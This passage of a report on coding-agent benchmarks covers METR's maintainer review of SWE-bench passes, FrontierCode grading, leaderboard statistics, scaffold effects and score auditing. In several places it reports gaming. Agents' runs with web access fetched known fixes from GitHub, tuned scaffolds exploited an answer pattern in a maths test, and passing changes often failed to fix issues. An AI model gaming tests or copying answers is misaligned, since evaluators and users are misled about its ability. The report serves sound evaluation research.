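Two other problems with the baseline could mean the true difference is larger or smaller than estimated. Some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, which are now part of their projects, and accepted them more readily, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Dividing by 0.68 also corrects only for good changes that reviewers reject, and reviewers presumably accept some bad ones too. If they accepted 10% of the bad changes, for example, only about 47% of the agents' passing changes would be good, instead of 55%.

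METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the hidden tests. If the tests reject much correct work, this assumption understates the merge rate. To check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes on 27 issues and found that the grader had rejected valid work on one issue. This suggests that such errors are rare, but the evidence is weak because METR did not choose the changes at random and 27 issues are too few to rule out an error rate above 10%. Correcting for the observed error rate barely changed METR's results.

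### Why maintainers refused changes that passed

The maintainers sorted their refusals into three main groups. Some changes did not properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The balance differed between models:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which a passing change did not fix the issue.
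- **Claude Opus 4** passed the hidden tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. On many tasks it had advanced from failing the tests to passing them with poorly written code.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.5** improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
- **GPT-5** passed about as many tasks as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

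Automated retests suggest that about 10% of passes on Verified are false. Much of the gap between that figure and METR's result probably comes from changes that maintainers refused only for their style, which are not false passes. The retests also covered different agents, and a test can only find faults in behaviour.

Some of the refusals, however, were over larger problems. METR repeated its analysis with a more lenient standard, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Its figures imply that about 57% of the agents' passing changes met this standard, compared with around 85% of the human changes.

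METR does not take the result as proof that agents cannot produce mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. METR expects better instructions to resolve many of the complaints about quality. A merge rate from everyday projects would reflect such revisions, but it would also depend on which tasks developers gave to agents and how much of the code the developers rewrote.

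In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time passed 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR now considers the slowdown slightly less surprising, because developers may still have to repair AI-written changes that pass the tests.

A 2025 METR study also compared test results with code review, on 18 tasks. It covered one model, and the reviewers were METR staff who knew the code was AI-written. Its tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. METR does not consider the two studies strictly comparable. The 2026 study has the more reliable design, but it covers small repairs, which give reviewers less code to object to.

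### Whether merge rates are rising

Maintainers' acceptance of agents' work seemed to improve more slowly than the automated scores. METR fitted a straight line to each measure against the models' release dates, and the line for merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. With a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Slower does not mean flat. Without the baseline adjustment, the difference between the two lines was 15.5 points a year, and the two differences together determine both slopes. Let *A* be the yearly rise in the automated score and *M* the yearly rise in the unadjusted merge rate:

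*A* − *M* = 15.5

*A* − *M*/0.68 = 9.6

These give an *M* of about 12.5 and an *A* of about 28. The adjusted merge rate therefore rose by about 18 points a year (*M*/0.68).

With only five models, a single one can shift the trend lines substantially. GPT-5 came out near the end of the period and had worse code quality than competing models, which pulls down the end of the merge-rate line. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, GPT-5 dropped out and the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Results also varied by project. Merge rates rose more slowly than automated scores in Sphinx and pytest, but seemed to rise faster in scikit-learn.

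AI Paper Delta's *Are LLM merge rates not getting better?* reports on a public re-analysis of whether merge rates were rising at all. METR's estimates of *time horizons* show why someone might ask. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

| Model, in order of release | Tasks passed, of 95 | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
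|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Every model beats the one before it on the hidden tests. The models don't improve steadily when judged by the maintainers' decisions, and on that measure GPT-5 is back at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level. But these horizons are unreliable because the shortest category of task in Verified is "under 15 minutes", so a horizon of two or eight minutes is extrapolated from very little data. METR is confident in the large difference between the last two columns but draws no firm conclusion about the rate of improvement.

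Any trend here depends heavily on the oldest model, which passed about half as many tasks as the others. Without it, the data cover only seven months of releases, and that is too short a period, with too few models, to show whether merge rates were rising or had stalled. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so it cannot show how maintainers would judge the models that now score above 90% on Verified.

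The difference itself is better established because it appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's figure may partly reflect one person's standards.

### FrontierCode

Maintainers cannot review every benchmark run, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to write their standards into the grader. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

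The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent also receives the project's general rules for tests and style. The grader then checks several things that SWE-bench ignores:

- **The agent's own tests** must fail on the original code. A test that passes before the fix would not have caught the bug.
- **Scope limits** set which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change.
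- **Code quality** is the job of a language model, which compares the change with criteria that the maintainer wrote.

Ordinary tests still check behaviour. A language model can adapt them to the names the agent chose, to avoid false fails like the one in the pylint task. This deals with the main weakness of overly strict tests, but the model could also change a test so that it no longer catches a real fault.

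Maintainers label each criterion as a blocker, which would stop them from merging, or as a lesser matter of quality. An agent that fails any blocker scores zero on the task. One that clears them all passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. The benchmark score is therefore not a merge rate:

score = pass rate × average share of criteria met by passing changes

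An agent that cleared every blocker in 60% of its runs and met 75% of the weighted criteria in those runs would score 45%. The score cannot exceed the pass rate, so anyone who reads it as the share of mergeable changes will underestimate the agent.

One task shows how strict the blockers can be. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to the standard error output, `std::cerr`. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scores zero.

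No test of the program's current output could catch that fault, which is a good reason to review code as well as run it. A contributor could correct this kind of fault in a minute after one comment, but FrontierCode gives the agent no chance to do so, a limitation it shares with METR's study.

Lu and colleagues tested their grading criteria carefully. Each task's author tried to pass it with deliberately bad code, then wrote a valid alternative solution to see whether the grader would wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks but describe it inconsistently, in one place as a lower rate of false passes than on SWE-bench Pro and in another as a reduction in all grading errors compared with "other leading benchmarks".

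They do not report how often maintainers would agree with the grader about the agents' changes, and they give no score for human programmers. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so a skilled human working from the same short request might also score well below 100%.

### Current scores on FrontierCode

FrontierCode was difficult for every model when it launched in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on those 50 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

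Cognition has revised the benchmark since then. Version 1.1 gives a zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 2.0 followed in October, with larger tasks from more projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports these scores, with each model at its best effort setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
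| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

Cognition has an interest in these results because SWE-2 is its own model. When it released SWE-2 in September, it advertised the model's score on version 1.1. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) puts the model within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. Six weeks later, on version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third place in this group to sixth, and its gap to the leader grew from under 5 points to more than 21.

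A drop like that could mean that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older version, but another comparison in the table counts against this. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, an existing model. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If the training had mostly fitted SWE-2 to the older benchmark, its lead should have shrunk on the new tasks. Cognition also published the less flattering result itself. But outsiders cannot check either version in detail because the tasks are private.

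Scores fell partly because the tasks are larger. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers than those in the original June version. Cognition also put more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which covers conditions that the request leaves out but an agent should infer from the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

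Such conditions are close to the underspecified requests that OpenAI counts as a flaw in SWE-bench. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have worked out the requirement. A programmer can find a repeated bug by reading the code, but not the function name in the pylint task. Many requirements will fall between these two, and on FrontierCode the maintainer who wrote the task judges those cases.

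The standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found cases the original had overlooked. An auditing agent found a security flaw in one of the merged changes. A score of 45.5% therefore does not mean that maintainers would reject more than half of Opus 5.5's everyday work. Subtracting it from the model's much higher score on SWE-bench Pro would not measure how many passing changes are unusable either, because the tasks differ.

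Cognition gave no scores on version 2.0 for the two leading models released in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Because Epoch AI is a research organisation, this result is only indirect evidence about whether a software project would merge the models' code.

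## Leaderboard records: close ranks and the effect of the scaffold

A leaderboard ranks one agent above another even if they are only one task apart. In July 2026 the top two entries for SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more were within 14 tasks of them. The benchmark's maintainers publish every entry's result on each task, so outsiders can check whether such small gaps mean anything. Liu and colleagues checked 254 entries from 2023 to 2025 this way, without running a model. Of these, 134 were for Verified, 84 for SWE-bench Lite, 24 for the full set of 2,294 tasks and 12 for SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images.

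### Tasks that do not separate the leaders

If two agents both solve a task, or both fail it, the task cannot show which agent is better. Liu and colleagues therefore define the *effective size* of a comparison as the number of tasks that some, but not all, of the compared agents solve. On Verified it falls quickly as the comparison narrows to the leaders:

| Entries compared | Solved by all | Solved by none | Effective size |
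|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Some of this fall occurs because a smaller group has fewer chances to disagree. Comparing groups of the same size removes this effect. The top ten entries disagree on 33% of the tasks in Verified, 54% in Lite and 52% in the full benchmark, so Verified is the most saturated of the three.

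The 51 tasks that none of the top ten solved could be hard or broken. Liu and colleagues compared them with the time estimates from Verified's original reviewers, who had rated 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten solved as taking under 15 minutes, but only 14% of the 51 unsolved ones. This suggests that difficulty explains much of the pattern, though a task can be both hard and flawed. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, failed only 22 or 23 tasks in all of Verified, so it must have passed at least 28 of the 51.

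*Nesting* measures how far the weaker agent's successes are also successes of the stronger one. If *A* is the set of tasks that the stronger agent solves and *B* the set that the weaker one solves, then:

nesting = (number of tasks in both *A* and *B*) / (number of tasks in *B*)

A value of 1 means that the stronger agent solves every task that the weaker one solves. Among the 16 entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the median was 0.935. It would be 0.774 if each agent's successes were spread at random over the 500 tasks.

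Liu and colleagues conclude that the leading agents have converged on the same problems. Comparison with a random baseline makes this look more remarkable than it is, because any two agents tend to solve the same easy tasks. Nesting exceeded the baseline at every level of ability, by the widest margin among the weakest agents (0.712 against 0.370).

Repeated runs of one agent are a more useful baseline. In a separate experiment, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash more than once on most of Verified and found that 6% to 8% of the results changed between runs. The top two leaderboard entries differ on 36 tasks, or 7.2%, which is about as much as two runs of the same agent. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty usually differ more, on a median of 61 tasks.

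### Testing whether one agent beats another

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the McNemar test shows whether the difference between their scores could easily be chance. It ignores the tasks on which they agree. Suppose the agents disagree on ten tasks, and agent A passes seven of these while agent B passes three. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7–3, in either direction, is:

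2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.34

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get seven, eight, nine or ten heads in ten tosses, out of 1,024 possible sequences. A result that would occur a third of the time by luck is no evidence that A is better. A 9–1 split would occur by luck 2% of the time, below the 5% threshold researchers usually use.

Liu and colleagues applied this test to each of the 29 neighbouring pairs in Verified's top thirty and found no significant difference in any pair. The median gap was one task. If two agents disagree on 61 tasks, one must solve at least 39 of those to pass the 5% threshold, which is a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 points. With one run each, a lead of fewer than six tasks cannot pass the threshold, however few tasks they disagree on.

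On the full benchmark, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. That set has more than four times as many tasks, and its 24 entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a median gap of 42 tasks between neighbours. The test therefore failed on Verified because the leaders' scores are close and the set has few tasks, not because SWE-bench results can never rank agents.

Two agents may differ in ability even when the test detects no difference, because a real advantage of two or three points would often go undetected on 500 tasks. Small differences can also add up. The test cannot separate any neighbouring pair in the top nine, but it does separate the first entry from the ninth, which is 18 tasks behind. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. Their rule divides the top thirty into groups of eight, twelve and ten, but when they correct for the number of statistical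 tests, which makes each one stricter, only two groups remain, of 19 and 11. The tiers therefore depend on the rule and do not mark natural levels of ability.

Dropping the tasks that every leader solves or every leader fails would not help separate neighbouring agents. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that divide the top twenty, the spread between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The significance test still separated no neighbours, because it had never used the dropped tasks. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with more tasks of the same kind, a benchmark would typically need about 26,000 tasks in total to make the present gaps significant within leading pairs that are not exactly tied. Fewer would be enough if the new tasks divided the agents more unevenly.

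### The same model in different scaffolds

Each leaderboard entry is a model in a particular scaffold, though leaderboards are often read as rankings of models. Liu and colleagues grouped the entries on Verified by model and compared scores across scaffolds. For models with at least two scaffolds, the median difference between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest range, 29.8 points, solving between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4 varied by 19.8 points across eight.

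These ranges are much wider than the 8.8 points between first and thirtieth place, but the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the top thirty are close partly as a result of being selected for high scores, while the ranges for each model include early and weak entries. A better comparison is with entries that share a model and scaffold but were submitted on different dates. There were five such groups, with a median range of 5.4 points. In one group, three versions of an agent from the company EPAM, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so one scaffold name may cover versions that perform very differently.

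Which scaffold scores higher can also depend on the model. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of scaffolds used with the same two models to see whether the gap between the scaffolds differed between the models. The gap differed significantly in six of nine comparisons, and in two of those the order reversed. EPAM's scaffold and Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps instead of letting the model choose its actions, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. No single correction for the scaffold could turn such results into a ranking of models.

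These records show an association between scaffolds and scores but cannot establish that the scaffold caused the difference. Each team chose its own model and scaffold, and a team with a better scaffold may also have spent more on each task, allowed more attempts or written better prompts. Entries that give the same model name may have used different versions of it. Only 61 of the 134 entries on Verified named a single identifiable model, so the others could not be compared. The entries also end in 2025, so they don't include the models that now score above 90%.

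### Experiments that change only the scaffold

Liu and Han ran a controlled comparison of scaffolds, which the leaderboard records do not provide. They tested seven models in three scaffolds and repeated some runs unchanged. The scaffolds, also called *harnesses*, were Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials with web access, 71% of the runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the known fix from GitHub.

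The table shows the pass rate on Verified tasks that reviewers had expected to take less than an hour. Two figures in a cell come from separate runs.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

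Most of the differences are small, and no scaffold is best for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffold changed a median of 13% of results, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Switching the model changed 26%.

OpenCode was an exception with two models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, and it led in both runs. These results support Liu and colleagues' finding that the best scaffold depends on the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Agents Fail* that the ranking of four scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark, although OpenCode came first on average.

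The repeated runs also show how easily a tester could report an effect that isn't there. In the second run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, and the difference was significant even after correction for multiple tests. In the first run the two had scored almost the same, and over both runs the difference was no longer significant.

Other experiments have found larger effects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds on 350 tasks in eight groups of programming languages. Most of the scaffolds were built for office work and web browsing as well as coding. With the model GLM 5.1, scores ranged from 62.9% to 73.1%. With Qwen 3.6-flash, two of the scaffolds differed by 24 points.

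Some scaffold effects have nothing to do with how well an agent programs. When Zheng and colleagues first connected one of the scaffolds, OpenClaw, to the benchmark with a minimal adapter, it scored 19.3%, and the grader couldn't apply 69% of its changes to the repositories. With a complete adapter and the same model, it scored 71.2%. A developer who connects a rival's scaffold carelessly could make it look far worse than it is.

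Together, the experiments suggest that good, mature scaffolds often perform about equally well, but that a poor match between model and scaffold can lower scores considerably. Liu and Han found small differences, but they compared three mature scaffolds under nearly the same conditions. The leaderboard includes much older scaffolds, some of which used several attempts per task, so its wide ranges may still be partly real.

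### How tuning to a benchmark inflates a score

Developers improve a scaffold by rewriting the prompts, changing the tools, adding retries or extending the time limit, and keeping what works. If they choose the best variant using the same tasks they later use for the published score, that score will usually overstate the variant's ability. The variant may have scored well by luck, and its settings may suit those tasks better than other work.

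The effect of luck can be calculated. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a scaffold that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 80%. On 500 tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

If the ten results are independent, the best will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, above the true rate. The developer can therefore expect to publish a score of nearly 83% without having improved anything.

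Results on the same tasks are not independent, because all the versions tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. Let *r* be the correlation between the results of any two versions, and *m* the expected lead of the best version in standard errors, which is 1.54 for ten versions. Then:

expected excess = *m* × standard error × √(1 − *r*)

Liu and Han's data give a realistic value for *r*. If two versions each pass 80% of the tasks and disagree on 7%, as two runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash roughly did, *r* is about 0.78. The excess then falls by half:

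| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess if independent | Expected excess if *r* = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |

Other agents vary more from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on individual Verified tasks, with three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points above the average.

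Luck alone could thus explain a lead of one to three points, which is more than the gap between most neighbours on the leaderboard, but not a lead of 15. If the versions really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Rerunning the winner removes the luck of a single run, but checking whether its settings are fitted to the benchmark requires new tasks.

Retries can raise a score much more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Counting a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests raised the average score from 67.6% to 82.0%. Users don't have hidden tests to pick out the right attempt, and when the model had to choose among its own five attempts, the average rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%. Users could get this four-point gain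 too, at about five times the cost.

### Automatic tuning and unseen tasks

Some developers now let AI agents tune the scaffold. An agent attempts a set of tasks, a second model reads the records and edits the scaffold's prompts or code, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually keep the version with the highest score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that this raised the average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by only about two points, even when the tuning program could see the test results, and that the gains carried over poorly to other tasks in the benchmark. Simple retries did better with the same number of attempts.

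In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where such gains come from. They compared each tuned scaffold with the original scaffold, run on an equal computing budget, and with a copy of the tuned scaffold without the shortcuts they could find. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, they attributed an average of 54% of the gain to shortcuts and 14% to extra computing.

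The clearest shortcut came from LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 questions used for tuning, one option said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option that said this was always the right answer. Three tuning programs found this pattern and made their scaffolds choose that option. One of the tuned scaffolds correctly answered all 53 unseen questions that had such an option, but only 31% of the others. Its score on unseen questions rose, but the gain came from a quirk in how the test was written.

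On SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues found shortcuts in only one of the five cases with a significant gain. But in two of the other four, the tuned scaffold did worse than the original on unseen tasks from the same benchmark. These two had gained 8.3 and 12.5 points during tuning, which is only four and six tasks if the tuning set had 48, as the percentages suggest. With so few tasks and many versions to choose from, the top-scoring version could easily have come out ahead by luck. When Ding and colleagues instead chose the version that did best on a separate set of tasks, results on unseen SWE-bench tasks were 8.5 points higher on average.

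### Memory, processors and time limits

The computers that run a benchmark can affect the score too. Each agent usually works in a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processor time. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, using the same Claude model and scaffold each time. The strictest setting stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit.

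The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than under the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources reduced container crashes but did not clearly improve the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes and other infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. With the extra memory, the agent could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before.

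One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some language models first installed several large Python packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the memory limit. Both approaches are valid, but which one passes depends on that limit. A customer whose computers have less memory than the benchmark allows may therefore get worse results than the score suggests.

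Memory matters less on SWE-bench, where increasing it to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 of the tasks, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched the configurations. Such comparisons include Anthropic's own models, but the advice doesn't favour any developer.

Evaluators must also decide how to score runs that hit a time limit. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran agents on 80 private tasks and stopped 81 of roughly 800 runs when time ran out. In 22 of these, the agent had already produced a change that passed the tests. Counting those 22 runs as passes rather than failures would raise the overall success rate by almost 3 points. Limits on turns and spending can affect scores even more, as GPT-5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest.

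A longer time limit does not always help. When Liu and Han reran OpenCode on the hardest tasks with a much longer limit, no run timed out, but the number of passes changed by only one. Most of the earlier timeouts were on tasks the model could not solve anyway.

### Shared scaffolds and launch tables

The simplest way to stop scaffolds from distorting a comparison of models is to use the same one for all of them. SWE-bench's default ranking for Verified now does this, using mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI reports that DeepSWE's leaderboard also uses mini-SWE-agent, runs the full set of tasks four times and lists how much reasoning effort each model used. According to the benchmark's page on Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks, all the leaderboard runs used one cloud service, which should also reduce differences in memory and processors.

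Even a shared scaffold can favour certain models, because some work better in one scaffold than another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Training can also cause such differences. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. A model trained in a scaffold like mini-SWE-agent may therefore have an advantage on these leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* adds that finding the limit of what a model can do requires running it in leading products such as Claude Code, which are harder to test reproducibly.

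The choice of scaffold made little difference for two Google models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% on Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% and 80.6%. Luck or a different time limit could explain gaps this small.

Launch announcements are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week and reported DeepSWE scores of 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026) explains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these figures come from separate tests with only partly disclosed settings. The top three are also too close to rank, because with DeepSWE's 113 tasks the standard error at these scores is about 4 points, even if repeated runs remove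 most of the variation within each task.

The tables in these announcements combine figures from several sources. Google and Meta say in their methodology notes that they took many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from the rivals themselves. OpenAI's table contains whole rows identical to Anthropic's. Marie does not object to reusing scores, which can be fairer than testing a competitor's model in an unfamiliar set-up. But the new model may get the latest scaffold, the highest effort setting and a search for the best configuration, while its rivals are represented by older results.

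The same model can also score very differently in different tables. On AutomationBench, another test of agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Differences of more than 20 points must come largely from the test conditions or the version of the benchmark. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, but by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's.

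Even the number of tasks can vary. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of Verified's 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. An agent that passes 80% of 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it passes. The true effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks, and calculated that leaving out the other 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

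### When a scaffold's gain is real

A company that sells a coding agent can reply that the scaffold is part of the product. Customers use the model and the scaffold together, so a score for the pair is more informative to them than a score for the model in a bare command line. If the model fixes more bugs with a better scaffold, the higher score reflects a real improvement.

Liu and Han found an example with Qwen3.8-27B, which often reached the maximum length for a response. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode did not. On the easier part of Verified, 34 of OpenCode's runs ended with a response cut off, and all but one failed. Continuing an interrupted answer would also help customers who use the model outside SWE-bench.

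Automatically tuned scaffolds can also help with new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 and then tested, unchanged, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On tasks not used in the tuning, Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. This 3.4-point gain was smaller than the 8-point gain on the tuning tasks, as one would expect if some of the tuning was specific to those tasks. By contrast, *TransHarness* (2026) reports that improvements on one set of tasks turned into losses on a new benchmark.

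The assumption that a developer's own scaffold gets the best performance from its model has less support. Arjmandi compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own scaffolds with DeepAgents, which is not tied to either company, on the 80 private tasks. Compared with their scores in DeepAgents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The margins of error were several times larger than these differences, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage, but there was no sign of a large one. Liu and Han cite another study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement with the same model but nearly doubled the amount of text processed.

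Scaffolds differ more consistently in cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, but one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. In Liu and Han's experiment, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash and brought no detectable gain in passes. With Claude Opus 5.5, costs differed by less than 10%. A customer choosing between two agents with similar scores may therefore learn more from comparing their costs than their ranks.

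## How to audit a coding score from start to finish

Each check on a score detects only some errors, so an evaluator who wants to rely on the score needs several checks. Their order matters because a cheap early check can make an expensive later one unnecessary. For example, if an agent copied its changes from GitHub, there is little point in paying maintainers to review them.

### Before the run

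An audit starts with a statement of what the score should show, such as that this model, in this scaffold and with these limits, can repair bugs in Python projects when nobody has published a fix. The auditor later uses the statement to decide what counts as an error. If customers will use the agent only on Django, for example, its familiarity with Django is part of the skill. The statement takes little time to write and discourages people from treating a score on small repairs as evidence about designing systems, but it does not reveal any fault in the benchmark.

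The evaluator then checks whether each request matches its tests. An automated review cost $0.42 per task on Verified. At that rate, reviewing the public part of Pro would cost about $300. Human review is far more expensive. OpenAI had five engineers assess each of the 286 tasks that its filter had flagged in Pro, for a total of 1,430 assessments. Even at half an hour each, those would take more than 700 hours.

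Checking the tasks mainly catches false fails. It misses most false passes, because a gap in the tests is often hard to notice until an agent's incorrect code passes. When Yao and colleagues wrote extra tests without looking at any agent's work, they caught only 13% of the false passes that their full audit found on the same three benchmarks.

An exposure check tests whether the model could have seen the tasks in training. Comparing the date of each fix with the model's training cutoff is quick if the developer publishes the cutoff, and searching public code takes little effort. *AgentSeal* reports that one text-matching check flagged 12 of Pro's 731 public tasks, and it warns against combining that result with other signals, such as whether the hidden tests are visible in the original pull request. These checks identify tasks the model could have seen, but measuring how much exposure raised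 its score requires comparable new tasks, which take much more work to produce.

### The run and its records

The evaluator runs the benchmark in a sealed environment and keeps the model version, scaffold, memory limit and time limit constant. Sealing the environment prevents the agent from looking up fixes, but not from using fixes the model memorized in training. The evaluator must do another full run if the published score came from an unsealed environment.

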